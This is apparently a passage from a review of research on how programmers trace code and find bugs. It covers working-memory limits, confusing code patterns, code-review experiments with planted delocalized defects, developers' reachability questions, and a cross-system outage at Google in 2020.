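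All four experiments used whole numbers and, at most, simple arithmetic. The programs had no loops or conditions and no purpose a programmer would recognise, and their variables never changed once they had a value. The absence of changing variables matters for bugs like the stale total. Crichton and colleagues suspect that replacing an old value in memory causes different kinds of interference from adding a new one, but they didn't test this.

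### Code that misleads

People also make errors when code looks familiar, because they expect it to do the usual thing. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people to predict the exact output of ten short Python programs. They averaged two years' experience with Python and seven with programming in general. Each program had two or three slightly different versions, and each person saw only one version of each. About 63% of the answers were perfect.

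Length was not the main difficulty. Nearly everyone could follow a 21-line program that computed the areas of two rectangles, but this one, shown here in current Python syntax, fooled most of the people who saw it:

```python
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print("The count is", i)

    print("Done counting")
```

In one short Python program, the last line of a loop prints "Done counting" and comes after two blank lines. The line is indented, so it belongs to the loop and the text appears four times, but 59% of the answers showed it only once, at the end. Without the blank lines, the figure was 15%. More experienced people did no better. People seem to have taken the gap as the end of the loop. Working-memory overload is not a good explanation, because there is almost nothing to remember, and neither is ignorance of the rule, because Python programmers know that indentation marks the body of a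 loop.

The longest program picked out certain numbers from each of two lists, then printed the numbers that the original lists had in common. The right answer was 8, 9 and 0, but 22% of people answered just 8, which is what the shortened lists had in common. This error resembles a swap between variables, but people with more Python experience were more likely to make it, which is hard to explain by limited working memory. Hansen and colleagues suggest that programmers learn to expect each step to use the results of the one before. If so, some swaps in other experiments may also come from expectation.

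Experience didn't always hurt. Hansen and colleagues predicted that experienced programmers would stumble over code that looked like a standard product and sum but started from the wrong numbers. But the standard version got the lowest marks, probably because people had to multiply 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 in their heads, while the product in one of the odd versions started at zero and stayed there. In another program, functions called `add_1` and `twice` appeared to change a number but didn't. About half of the participants got this wrong, and those with more Python experience were less likely to do so.

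Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, looked for the smallest pieces of code that mislead people. They took 19 candidate patterns from the winners of a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs, and wrote short snippets with each pattern and equivalent snippets without it. When 73 people worked out the output by hand, 15 of the patterns, which the researchers call atoms of confusion, caused significantly more errors than the plain versions. The most confusing pattern was a number like `013`, which means eleven in C because a leading zero marks the number as base eight. The share of correct answers was 60 percentage points lower for `013` than for a plain `11`. The researchers then gave 43 people four longer programs from the contest, with or without the atoms. People were five times as likely to get the entire output right when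 the atoms were removed.

These patterns also appear outside contests, about once every 23 lines in 14 popular C and C++ projects, according to *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018). In *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021), Langhout and Aniche tested 14 such patterns in Java on 132 computer science students, and seven of the patterns made mistakes between 2.7 and 56 times as likely.

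These results don't show that the readers ran out of memory, and a later experiment suggests that they mostly didn't. For *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues asked five students and nine professional programmers to talk through eight snippets each. The participants gave 17 wrong answers, 14 of which came from four of the students. The researchers attributed 13 of the 17 entirely to missing or mistaken knowledge, such as not knowing what the zero in `013` means. Lapses of attention contributed to the other four but fully explained only one. In that case, a man with 39 years of programming experience correctly said that `V1` was 2 and `V2` was 1, then wrote the values down in reverse. The digits in the names may have misled him.

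The recordings also showed that some people reached correct answers by faulty reasoning. One professional believed that C gives "and" and "or" equal priority. C gives "and" higher priority, but the snippet he was reading produced the same result under either rule. An experimenter who checks only the answers will miss such misunderstandings, and so will a reviewer who tries a single example and finds that it works.

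### Do people with better memories do better?

If working memory limits what people can trace, those with more of it should have an advantage. In 2011, Bergersen and Gustafsson reported that working memory affected programming skill through knowledge. On this account, a good working memory helps people learn about programming, and this knowledge makes them more skilled. Differences in working memory should then matter little for overall skill among people who know the same amount about programming.

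Piantadosi, Scalabrino and colleagues, in *Do Attention and Memory Explain the Performance of Software Developers?*, gave 32 people, mostly students, two bugs to fix and two features to write. They measured attention and memory separately with standard psychological tests. Years of programming experience were significantly related to how well the finished code worked, but none of the test scores were. Immediate recall scores were significantly related to how long people took. They also describe an experiment by Oliveira and others in which 109 developers looked for security mistakes in the way code used ready-made functions. Scores on cognitive tests didn't predict who would find the mistakes, and a repeat of the experiment gave similar results.

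In *Developers' Visuo-spatial Mental Model and Program Comprehension*, Bouraffa, Fuhrmann and Maalej (2023) asked 20 people, most of them working developers, to trace features and find the causes of bugs in a real scrapbook app of about 15,000 lines. Half of them viewed the files in ordinary tabs, and the other half could arrange the files on a large canvas. Everyone then took a memory test that involved repeating the order in which squares lit up. Neither the canvas nor the test score had a significant effect on speed or accuracy.

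Agreement among these null results across different tasks is some evidence that memory makes no difference, but it is weak. With 32 people, an ordinary correlation must reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would usually miss a modest benefit. The 20 people in the canvas experiment also had similar memory scores, averaging 67 out of 75 with a standard deviation of 6.

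People with weaker memory may also compensate by keeping their files tidy and marking up code, which could make them as accurate as people with stronger memory even though memory matters. On the canvas, those with lower memory scores tended to keep fewer files open, sometimes in a tidy arrangement, while those with higher scores left many lying around. Across the whole group, people with higher scores spent less time marking up code. Neither Piantadosi nor Bouraffa and their colleagues compared errors that depend on two facts with errors that depend on five, where memory should matter most.

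### Brain and eye measurements

Siegmund, Kästner and colleagues (2014) tried to observe the mental effort itself. For *Understanding Understanding Source Code with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, they scanned 17 people reading 12 short Java programs. The scanner tracks blood oxygen, which rises in active parts of the brain. In one task, people worked out what a program would print. In the other, they looked for mistakes such as mismatched quotation marks in nearly identical code, which they could do without understanding it. Comparing the two tasks removed the activity that comes from simply looking at code and left activity in five regions that other research associates with working memory, attention and language.

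The brain scans support the view that tracing uses working memory, and they don't depend on participants' answers or introspection. But a brain region can be involved in several mental processes, so its activity is only indirect evidence of any one process. The scans also provide very little information about errors. The signal takes about five seconds to peak, which is too slow to show which line caused trouble. The experimenters also needed programs that people could finish, so they chose them after a pilot in which about 90% of the answers were correct.

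Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, compared line-by-line reading with reading helped by familiar cues, such as meaningful names. According to Piantadosi and colleagues' summary, the cues made comprehension easier and reduced brain activity in the 11 people scanned. Chunking would predict this, but the result doesn't show whether the readers recognised the right pattern.

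Electrodes on the scalp respond much faster than a brain scanner. In *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), researchers matched the electrical signal to the moments when people's eyes rested on an atom of confusion, and found a distinct response over the front of the head. This response could mean that the reader was confused or that she had noticed that the code was misleading.

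In *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, Peitek, Bergum and colleagues (2022) used electrodes and an eye tracker to record 37 participants as they read up to 32 Java snippets each. Participants studied the code first, then saw an input and chose the output from four options. The researchers scored each person by correct answers per minute. High scorers returned less often to parts they had already read (a correlation of −0.37). They also showed slightly less mental load, but that correlation was close to zero (−0.09). Years of programming correlated only weakly with the score (0.15), in contrast to Piantadosi and colleagues' result. People's own estimates of how they compared with their peers correlated much more strongly with it (0.59).

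The high scorers also looked at only 69% of the code elements, on average, by the end of a task. Skipping the rest is efficient on a 20-line snippet, since much of the text is routine, but a reader can't know in advance that a skipped part is harmless. Peitek and colleagues mention an experiment in which experts overlooked obvious syntax errors that beginners consistently noticed.

The results for individual snippets show that effort predicts errors poorly. People spent an average of 27 seconds on a snippet called SmallGauss, and half of them got it right. They spent 102 seconds on IsAnagram, and 87% got it right. A reader who doesn't realise that a snippet is difficult has no reason to slow down, so her brain activity and eye movements may look normal while she makes a mistake.

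Results for another pair of snippets may reflect reasoning depth. Both use recursion, in which a function calls itself. In RecursivePower, which raises a number to a power, each call waits for one simpler call, and 94% of people answered correctly. The Ackermann function is also only a few lines long, but it uses the result of one call to itself as the input to another, so unfinished calls pile up. Only 5 of 36 people got it right, fewer than the 9 expected from guessing among the four options. But Peitek and colleagues didn't design the snippets for this comparison, and raising a number to a power is far more familiar, so prior knowledge may explain much of the gap.

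### From ten lines to a real program

Tracing a program in the laboratory is harder in some ways than at work, where programmers have meaningful names, can take notes and can usually run the code. In other ways it is easier, because real code can have more variables to keep track of. Crichton and colleagues analysed Python's standard library and found functions with up to 18 variables in use at the same time, far more than participants in their experiments could recall.

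Small error rates also compound. If a reader traced each line correctly 98% of the time, and her mistakes were independent, she would trace ten lines without a mistake in 82% of attempts, but a hundred lines in only 13%. Real mistakes aren't independent, and people notice and correct some of them. Even so, nobody could review a large change by tracing every line, so experienced readers rely on recognising patterns and skipping code. Both habits worked well in the experiments as long as the code was conventional.

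A reviewer who wants to know whether the total is right for any cart has to remember conditions, such as "this list may be shorter than before", instead of numbers. Crichton and colleagues think this takes even more working memory than tracing with concrete values, though they haven't measured it. The reviewer also has to consider that the code may be wrong. Gopstein and colleagues told their participants that every program ran without error, and several used this to rule out interpretations. One dropped his objection to a snippet because he remembered that every program was supposed to work.

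Someone reading a ten-line program doesn't have to search for the relevant lines. In the scrapbook app, participants often marked the wrong files even though they had tools that jumped to a function's definition or listed its uses. Bouraffa and colleagues scored their answers from 0 to 1, with 1 for marking exactly the right files. The average was 0.84 on a task about how the app saves data, but only 0.44 on a bug that involved seven files. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the number of files may not fully explain the gap. Still, many participants failed to find some of the code they needed, so their memory for its details could not have made a difference.

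## Code review experiments with planted defects

Unlike someone in a tracing experiment, a code reviewer has to find errors without knowing how many there are or where. To measure how well reviewers do this, experimenters plant defects in code and count how many each reviewer finds. A reviewer's effectiveness is the share of the defects in the code that she finds.

Baum and colleagues used this method to test whether people with larger working memories find more errors. They counted localized and delocalized defects separately, which makes their experiment more relevant to reasoning depth than the other studies of programmers' memory.

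### Fifty reviewers and 22 defects

The code came from jEdit, an open-source text editor for programmers. Every participant first reviewed a small change, which let users rearrange the columns of a file list, and then two large ones in random order. Change A replaced the way the editor runs file operations in the background, and change B extended its search feature. Three of the 22 defects were already in the original code, and the researchers added the rest. The defects ranged from a misspelled message to a possible stall in code that runs in several threads. Two of the researchers independently judged which defects were delocalized, then compared their answers and settled on six.

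Fifty people finished all three reviews, and 46 of them were professional developers. Fifteen worked one at a time in a quiet room at a software company, and the others took part online. They read the old and new code side by side in a browser, where they could search the text and expand a method to see all of it. They had no development tools and couldn't open the rest of the editor's code, though they didn't need it to find the defects.

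This setup removes some of the usual reasons for missing an error. Participants had no deadline and knew they were looking for mistakes in how the code works, and the researchers asked them to report anything suspicious even if they weren't sure. However, only participants who found more defects per hour than the median could enter a draw for three €200 prizes, which may have encouraged some to hurry.

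At the end, 45 of the 50 participants took a memory test. They saw letters one at a time, with a sum to solve after each, and then had to recall the letters. The lists were three to seven letters long, and the maximum score was 50.

### Memory scores and delocalized defects

Reviewers with higher memory scores found more delocalized defects but no more localized ones. Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of reviewers, was 0.24 for delocalized defects and −0.01 for localized ones. Tau is 1 if the reviewer with the higher memory score always finds more defects, −1 if that reviewer always finds fewer, and around 0 if there is no relation. Ignoring ties, 0.24 means the reviewer with the higher memory score found more delocalized defects in about 62% of pairs. If memory made no difference, a correlation that strong would turn up about 2% of the time.

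The difference between the two correlations is more informative than the size of either, because someone who is generally cleverer, keener or more experienced should find more defects of both kinds. Localized defects were also measured better, because there were 16 of them, so noise probably doesn't explain why they showed no relation with memory. However, the researchers didn't test whether the two correlations differ, and with 45 people, each has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way.

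Baum and colleagues concluded from a scatter plot of the results that a high memory score seems to be necessary, but not sufficient, for finding many delocalized defects. Half of the participants scored 45 or more, so there were very few low scorers to test whether a high score is necessary. Many scores were also close to the maximum, which made it hard to tell the best memories apart and may have hidden part of the relationship.

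Time spent reviewing mattered more than memory, and had a correlation of 0.44 with the number of delocalized defects found and 0.28 with the number of localized ones. In the researchers' statistical model, scoring ten points higher on the memory test was associated with finding about 0.9 more of the six delocalized defects, and so was reviewing for 40 more minutes. Working in the company's quiet room was associated with nearly as large an increase, although people there tended to have slightly lower memory scores. The model probably exaggerates all three effects, because an automatic procedure chose its factors from a longer list by how well they fitted the data.

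### Which defects the reviewers missed

If having to combine information from several places in the code makes a defect harder to see, reviewers should find delocalized defects less often. Detection rates calculated from the average counts that Baum and colleagues report don't consistently show this.

| Change | Lines of new code shown | Localized defects found | Delocalized defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
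| Small | 31 | 50% (of 2) | 76% (of 1) |
| A | 490 | 35% (of 7) | 35% (of 2) |
| B | 233 | 41% (of 7) | 21% (of 3) |

Across all three changes, reviewers found about 40% of the localized defects and 35% of the delocalized ones. The gap was clear only in change B.

One explanation is that delocalized defects differ a lot in depth. The ones in the small change and change A were all swapped arguments, a shallow error like the one in the checkout. The three in change B were of other kinds, and people found them much less often. A limit on reasoning depth would produce this pattern, but three defects are too few to establish such a limit, since any could have been hard to find for an unrelated reason.

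### The same mistake in a small change and a large one

The swapped arguments allow a fairer comparison because the type of mistake stays the same while the amount of code changes. Of the 25 people who went straight from the small change to change A, 19 found the swap in the small change. Only nine found the first of the two swaps in change A, and eight found the second. Nobody who had missed the swap in the small change found either swap in change A.

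Ten people found a swap in the small change but missed the first swap in the review that followed. They evidently knew that the order of arguments matters, so not knowing the language can't explain their misses. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, even though the small change always came first, because the 25 people who reviewed change A last did about as well on it as those who reviewed it earlier. Ten of the 25 found one swap and eight found the other.

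The large change was harder in several ways. The small change had only 31 lines, so many reviewers could probably see the call and the definition together. In change A, they had to remember one of them or search for it among 15 separate pieces of code. Also, 64 of the 100 reviews of large changes showed the pieces in a deliberately poor order, as part of another test.

But people also read the large change much faster. They spent an average of eight and a half minutes on the small change, or 16 seconds a line, and 24 minutes on the large one, or three seconds a line. Some of the faster reading was sensible, because much of the large change was code that had only moved. If overloaded memory had caused the drop in swaps found, the drop should have been bigger for people with lower memory scores. The researchers tested for this and found nothing close to significant. They say they can't tell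 whether people were overloaded or had decided to put in less effort.

Participants spent 30 minutes on their first large review and 21 on their second. They found 24% fewer localized defects the second time, but just as many delocalized ones (0.68 on average, compared with 0.66). Half of the participants saw each change first, so the code was equally hard in both positions. Familiarity with the editor may have made up for the shorter time. It's also possible that people who take longer find more delocalized defects because they are more thorough, in which case an extra half hour might not help a hasty reviewer much.

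### Students inspecting object-oriented code

The term "delocalized defect" comes from earlier experiments with students at the University of Strathclyde. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes three of them. In the first, 41 third-year computer science students had two hours to inspect about 200 lines of Java. The code extended a library system like those they had just spent weeks designing and programming. Each of the two versions of the code contained ten defects, and the students found about six and a half on average.

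Dunsmore then labelled each defect with keywords, such as the size of the method it was in and whether it involved missing code, and used data-mining software to look for what the hard ones had in common. Eight defects were hard, in that no more than half of the students found each one. Six of these required information from outside the 200 lines, compared with only three of the 12 easier defects. Two of those three clashed with the class diagram and with what the students knew about libraries, and the third was easy to guess.

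One of the six planted defects was in a routine that deletes expired reservations. The routine compared today's date with a whole reservation instead of with the reservation's date. Java allowed this because the comparison accepts any type of object. To be sure that this was wrong, a reader had to know something about four classes, three of them from Java's standard library. Half of the students found the defect.

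Nobody found a loop that deleted items from a list while stepping through it. When such a loop deletes item 3, the old item 4 becomes item 3, and the loop goes on to position 4 without checking the item that moved. Tracing the loop on a list with two adjacent expired items would reveal the bug, but the reader has to keep track of both the list and the position as they change. She also has to know that Java closes the gap after a deletion, which some students may not have known.

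Dunsmore and colleagues got the idea of delocalized defects by examining what the students had missed, so those results can't also confirm it. In the second experiment, Dunsmore planted equal numbers of localized and delocalized defects in two extensions to a hotel booking system. The results came from 53 students, who had 90 minutes for each inspection. When they read however they liked, they found an average of 3.4 of 13 defects in one extension and 3.0 of ten in the other, and reported about five false alarms each. The three defects that everyone missed were all delocalized, and most of the others were found by fewer than 39% of readers.

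The one big exception was a defect that 79% of the students found. The code called a method that counts days when it needed one that counts half days, and the right method was in a related class that the students were also inspecting. An unused method with a suitable name is a strong hint, so a reader could notice this error without following the calculation.

The students missed some defects even after looking at the relevant facts. Dunsmore reports that, for most of the defects that involved Java's online documentation, at most a quarter of the students who read the relevant page found the defect. The documentation may have been unclear, or the students may have been bad at using it.

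Swapped arguments appeared in this experiment too. Of the 28 students who read freely, 75% found them. Another 25 students read in a prescribed order, summarising each method as they went, and only 32% found the error. By the time they reached the call, they had already read and summarised the definition. Dunsmore suggests that the procedure discouraged them from looking back. But a reader who remembered the parameter order wouldn't have needed to look back, so it's likely that many students had forgotten it or never taken it in.

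The students' results also complicate the finding about time. In the first experiment, the nine who found the most defects took 71 minutes on average, and the seven who found the fewest took 89. These students worked under exam conditions, whereas most of Baum's reviewers were at their own computers and could stop whenever they wanted. Reviewers who are free to stop may take longer because they are making more effort, while those who aren't may take longer because they find the task difficult.

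### What reviewers read, and in what order

To find out what the students read, Dunsmore asked them to write down the time whenever they started on a method. More than half of the free readers began by reading the code in the order they received it, and most later returned to selected methods. Just under half of the 12 who found the most defects had followed calls from one method to another. The nine who found the fewest had all read in the given order. Following calls may help because the reader sees related lines closer together in time, or it may simply be what better programmers do.

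Professional reviewers only loosely follow the order in which files are shown. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, analysed logs of 292 reviews at a company with about 20 developers. Reviewers started with the first file shown in 53% of the sessions, and 37% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list. In 55% of the sessions, they opened files that weren't part of the change. A reviewer would have to do this to check, for example, that no other code updates a total.

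Public review records show a similar pattern. *Not One to Rule Them All* (Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) examined the order of reviewers' comments in 23,241 pull requests on GitHub, which lists changed files alphabetically. In 44.6% of them, the reviewer went back up the list at least once. That is less often than random order would produce. If reviewers who commented on three files did so in random order, at least 83% would depart from alphabetical order, but only 52% did. Some of the out-of-order reviews went from the largest change to the smallest, or covered the tests first, though with so few files a match can easily be accidental. Comments are also only a rough guide to reading order, because a reviewer may read everything before writing anything.

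Baum and colleagues theorized that reviewers would do better if the tool put related pieces of code next to each other, because they would have less to remember. To test this, they showed many of the large changes in a poor order. Eighteen people reviewed one large change in a good order and another in a bad order, with the pieces of each file kept together in both. They found a median of 8.7 defects per hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. Another 18 people reviewed changes in orders that could also mix pieces from different files. Their median was also higher with the good order (9.4 versus 7.0), but their average was slightly higher with the bad one.

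None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants but had only 50, split into three groups. The most suggestive result came from 11 people with below-median memory scores in the comparison that kept files together. They found 10.1 defects per hour with the good order and 5.3 with the bad one. This fits the theory, under which people with less working memory should benefit most from a better order, but 11 people are too few to rely on.

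A file's position in a code review can affect whether reviewers find its defects, even when its contents stay the same. Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022), in *First Come First Served*, found that earlier files received more comments across 219,476 pull requests, even after controlling for the number of added lines and other factors. Comments measure attention better than they measure success, as *Does Order Matter?* (2026) points out, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment with planted defects. They gave the same code to two groups and switched the positions of the files that contained the defects. Position had no effect for one type of defect, but the odds of finding the other type were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if 60% of reviewers would find such a defect in the first file, about 35% would find it in the last.

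Moving a file to the end of a list doesn't change what a reviewer needs to know or how many facts she has to combine. *Does Order Matter?* reports that reviewers in the experiment also spent significantly less time on later files, so at least some misses come from declining attention or effort. This could explain part of the gap between the small and large changes in Baum's experiment, because a reviewer has more opportunity to lose interest over 490 lines than over 31.

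### Whether memory is the cause

Baum and colleagues describe their result as an association because experimenters can't ethically alter people's working memory to see how their reviews change. They checked several other explanations, such as experience and tiredness, but didn't separately measure general intelligence, which is related to memory scores. Intelligence could explain the result only if it helped reviewers find delocalized defects but not localized ones. That could happen if intelligence mainly helps people relate several things at once, but this explanation would be close to the working-memory one.

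Dropout may have made memory look less important than it is. Of the 92 people who completed the small review, 42 left before the end. They tended to have less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small change, so the results may be missing many of the people whom the large changes overwhelmed.

The setting also differed from ordinary code review. In a normal development environment, a reviewer can jump from a call to its definition in a second, which should make swapped arguments easier to catch. But the three changes contained about one defect for every 34 lines, far more than most professional code, and reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to stay alert. One participant remarked that he rarely saw code that bad.

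As of late 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the test of memory and planted code defects. Among the closest studies, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eyes as they read code with planted faults, including wrong variables and wrong function calls, but the researchers didn't measure who found them. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) concerns people who check software requirements, written as text or drawn as diagrams, rather than code. The evidence that memory matters for delocalized defects therefore still comes from 45 people and six defects, half of them swapped arguments.

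Researchers repeating the experiment could learn more from each miss by questioning the reviewer afterwards. They could ask a reviewer who missed swapped arguments to state the argument order in the call and in the definition, first from memory and then with both lines in view. If the reviewer had read both lines but couldn't recall the order, and saw the mistake as soon as the lines were side by side, memory would be a likely cause.

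## Field studies of bugs that cross files and components

Everything Baum's reviewers needed to find the defects was on their screens. Programmers debugging at work often don't know which of several thousand files to open, and they may search for an hour before they have anything to reason about. Researchers who observe them see realistic difficulties, but give up much of the control they would have if they planted the defects themselves.

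### What can run before or after a line

In *Developers Ask Reachability Questions* (2010), LaToza and Myers argue that much of this work consists of one kind of search. A reachability question asks which statements of a certain kind can run before or after a given point in a program, counting only the paths that a real execution could take. LaToza and Myers define it in terms of traces. A trace lists the statements that one execution runs, in order, with the values of the variables at each step. The question specifies which traces to search (where they start, where they end and any conditions) and which statements to look for. For the online shop, "What changes the cart's items between `add` and the charge?" becomes:

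```
find writes(items) in traces(shop, add, charge, ?)
```

The question mark means there are no further conditions. The answer includes the line in `checkout` that drops sold-out items. A reader needs that line to notice the stale total.

A text search for `items` would be enough in a three-file shop program. Larger programs are harder because the usual tools list every call in the text, including many that can never lead to the code the developer is investigating. One developer wanted to find "all of the events that cause this guy to get updated", meaning a part of the program he planned to change. Dozens of methods sent events through a shared channel, but only a few of those events triggered the update, and his tools couldn't show him which. He guessed, wrote the change, tested it and found that it could never have worked.

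He was one of 13 developers whom LaToza and Myers observed in a laboratory. Each spent an hour and a half on each of two changes to jEdit, the text editor that Baum later used. None of them knew its code, which had about 55,000 lines. Half of the changes they made contained a bug. LaToza and Myers could connect eight of these 16 faulty changes to a reachability question. In about six of the eight, the developer had assumed something false about what leads to what instead of asking.

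The code that would have corrected these beliefs was often close by. Two of the bugs came from the belief that a method ran only after the program had made a certain call. The method also ran when that call had not been made, and the code that showed this was one or two calls away. Across the eight bugs, the nearest relevant code was an average of 1.75 calls away when the developer was wrong about what happens before a line, and 3.5 when he was wrong about what happens after it. Almost anyone can keep a chain of two calls in mind, so the length of the chain is a poor explanation for these errors.

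The number of call chains better explains mistakes about what happens before a line. If every method has ten callers, there are 100 routes to a line from two calls back and 1,000 from three, and the developer has to work out which of them can really happen. LaToza and Myers found that doing this by hand was nearly impossible where many routes met. Developers made mistakes about what happens after a line for a different reason, which was that they saw no need to look. One developer thought a method was fast enough to run more often, but it sent an event that triggered a very slow library function four calls later. He saw nothing on the screen that gave him a reason to follow the calls that far. Similarly, the Fortran programmer copied the line about the count of changes without checking what the count was for.

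Knowing better techniques didn't prevent the bugs. Two participants didn't realise that the debugger could show the chain of calls leading to the current line, and spent 16 and 10 minutes finding a method by other means. The three most experienced participants knew this and copied the whole chain into a text file to study it, yet they still introduced three of the eight bugs. However, the experimenters had deliberately chosen parts of jEdit that its programmers had labelled as hacks, and one participant compared the tasks to a "bad day" at work.

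LaToza and Myers surveyed 460 developers at Microsoft about 12 questions of this type. The developers reported asking more than nine a day, and on average they rated 4.1 of the 12 as at least somewhat hard to answer. The hardest and most frequent was "What are the implications of this change?" Difficulty was almost unrelated to years of professional experience (a correlation of −0.01) or to time spent in the current codebase (−0.07). This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code isn't the main cause of the difficulty. However, developers who have spent longer in a codebase may get harder assignments, and half of the respondents had been in theirs for a year or less.

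LaToza and Myers then observed 17 of the company's developers for about 90 minutes each as they worked on real tasks. Debugging took 33% of the time, and working out the implications of possible changes took another 28%. They examined the five longest stretches of each activity, and in nine of those ten, the developer's main question was a reachability question. One developer spent 83 minutes finding out how a data structure changed between two points in the code. Another followed calls for 51 minutes to explain a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever.

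These times don't measure reasoning depth. In the longest debugging session, which took 66 minutes, the developer was looking for the code that produced an error message. He searched for the message text and found nothing, tried following the calls but lost track of which path the program would take, and switched to the debugger. There he learned that his project was set up wrongly, which had spoiled both the search and the debugging. After he fixed the setup, the same search found the message, but many methods could have triggered it, so he went back to the debugger. He needed very few facts at any one moment and spent most of the session looking for them.

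### Following values and keeping one's place

When a program prints a wrong number, a natural way to find the bug is to trace the number back through the values that produced it. In 1982, Mark Weiser tested whether programmers do this. In his experiment, as summarised in *Studying the advancement in debugging practice of professional software developers* (Perscheid, Siegmund and colleagues, 2016), programmers debugged short programs containing a planted bug and then tried to recognise statements from them. They recognised statements that affected the faulty one, or that it affected, better than unrelated statements. Weiser called such a set of connected statements a slice. A slice can be scattered across a program, so his result suggests that programmers group lines in memory by how values flow as well as by where the lines are on the page.

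Tracing a value backwards doesn't lead to every error. A programmer who starts from the stale `cart.total` arrives at `add`, which is correct, but never at the line that drops sold-out items, because that line doesn't set the total. LaToza and Myers also found, in laboratory and field observations, that only one of developers' 17 important reachability questions was about where a value came from. Most were about what else the program does, and when.

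Much of the effort in either kind of search goes into moving around the code. LaToza and Myers cite an experiment in which Amy Ko and colleagues timed ten students on a laboratory task. The students spent 22% of their time reading code, 20% editing it, and 29% searching or following connections from one piece of code to another. They also lost information they had found and had trouble returning to where they had found it.

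The eight professional developers whom Perscheid and colleagues watched at four German companies formed a hypothesis about a bug, tested it and moved on to the next, without taking notes or marking their results in the code. LaToza and Myers describe a developer in the middle of such a search keeping track of the question, the possible answers and what she has found so far, while colleagues interrupt her. After an interruption the file is still open, but it doesn't show which callers she had ruled out or why. If she has forgotten and has no notes, she must either check the callers again or trust a vague impression that they were fine. Starr and Storey (2026) describe troubleshooting as unusually draining because it makes sustained demands on attention and working memory. They offer a theory of what makes the work hard and don't measure how many bugs people miss as a result.

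### When the cause is over before the symptom appears

In 1992, the psychologist Marc Eisenstadt posted requests on several online forums for stories about "particularly thorny bugs" in large programs, and 78 people replied. According to his summary, which McCormick (1997) reprinted, half of the difficulties came from either a large gap in time or space between the cause and the symptom or bugs that made debugging tools unusable.

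In one story from *'My Hairiest Bug' War Stories* (Eisenstadt, 1997), developers had raised the number of files their program could have open to 100, but a standard library it used had room for only 60. When the program opened too many files, the library wrote past the end of its own list and damaged the records next to it, which the program used to allocate memory. The program crashed only when it next relied on those records, in code that had nothing to do with files. The person who solved it took 12 hours, and it helped that he happened to remember how the library numbered its files. He wrote that debugging tools were no use because the cause came so much earlier than the crash.

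Eisenstadt's collection is weak evidence about how common such bugs are. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Reviews of Eisenstadt Paper* notes that he had only 59 usable stories from volunteers, that nobody verified them, and that he invented the categories and sorted the stories into them without a second opinion. Many of the bugs also depended on the programming language. McCormick reviewed 41 of them and judged that the language Ada would have caught 15 of the 17 that were in the programs themselves. He was writing for a website that promotes Ada, but the point is sound, because if a program stops as soon as it writes outside a list, the symptom appears in the same place as the cause.

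Better languages haven't eliminated the distance between a bug's cause and its symptom, however. Perscheid and colleagues asked 303 developers Eisenstadt's questions about the hardest bug they had ever faced. That distance was again the most common reason the bugs were hard, although memory errors accounted for only 42 of them and design faults for 82. Fixing the bug took a week or more in 181 cases, and 46 developers never fixed theirs.

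Stored state can separate a bug's cause from its symptom, whatever safety checks the language has. One component writes a value that is correct under some rule, such as "the total equals the sum of the items". Something then changes so that the rule no longer holds, and another component later reads the value and relies on the rule. The two components may never call each other, in which case a tool that follows calls won't connect them. A debugger that stops at the symptom shows only the calls still in progress, and the call that wrote the value finished long ago. The stored value has no record of when the program wrote it or what it meant at the time.

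Another of Eisenstadt's correspondents lost "one miserable summer" to a bug caused by the two meanings of zero in his program. The program kept a list in which positive numbers were values and negative numbers were status codes. Zero was legal as either, though rare as a value. Each routine made sense when read alone, but one stored a zero as a value, and another later read it as a status and changed it.

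### The zero that took Gmail offline

A zero with two meanings also contributed to one of Google's best-known outages. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, use it to introduce what they call cross-system interaction failures, in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification but the combination fails. They attribute 11 of 55 incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services to failures of this type. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes Google's explanation, and SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week’s outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) describes how it ended:

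1. Google's User ID Service stores the identity and login credentials of every account. For security, it rejects requests when it detects that its data is out of date.
2. In October 2020, engineers registered the service with a new system for managing quotas, which are limits on the computing resources that each service may use. They left parts of the old quota system in place.
3. Those parts reported that the User ID Service was using zero resources.
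4. A grace period on enforcing quotas was in force, so the wrong figure had no effect for weeks.
5. The grace period ended, and the automated system cut the service's quota to suit a service that used nothing. Google had safety checks against unintended cuts, but they didn't cover a reported load of zero for a single service.
6. Without enough resources, the service's account data became outdated, so it started rejecting requests. On 14 December, people around the world couldn't log in to Gmail, YouTube and other services for 47 minutes.

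According to Tang and colleagues, the zero came from a monitor that was no longer registered to watch the service. It meant roughly that the load wasn't being measured, but the quota system treated zero as the expected load. Before October, it was reasonable to treat the reported figure as real usage. The migration made that assumption false but didn't change how the figure looked.

Each step in this chain is simple. As with the stale total, a reader can combine the facts two at a time. For example, the report is zero and quotas follow reports, so the quota will fall once the grace period ends. It would have been harder to suspect that these facts belonged together, because they concerned two quota systems, a set of safety checks, a login service and a date. It is debatable whether the case fits Tang and colleagues' definition, since Google called the zero an incorrect report, which suggests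 that one of the systems was simply wrong. Public incident reports are short, and the researchers say they had to use their judgement in classifying them.

### Would reading the other component be enough?

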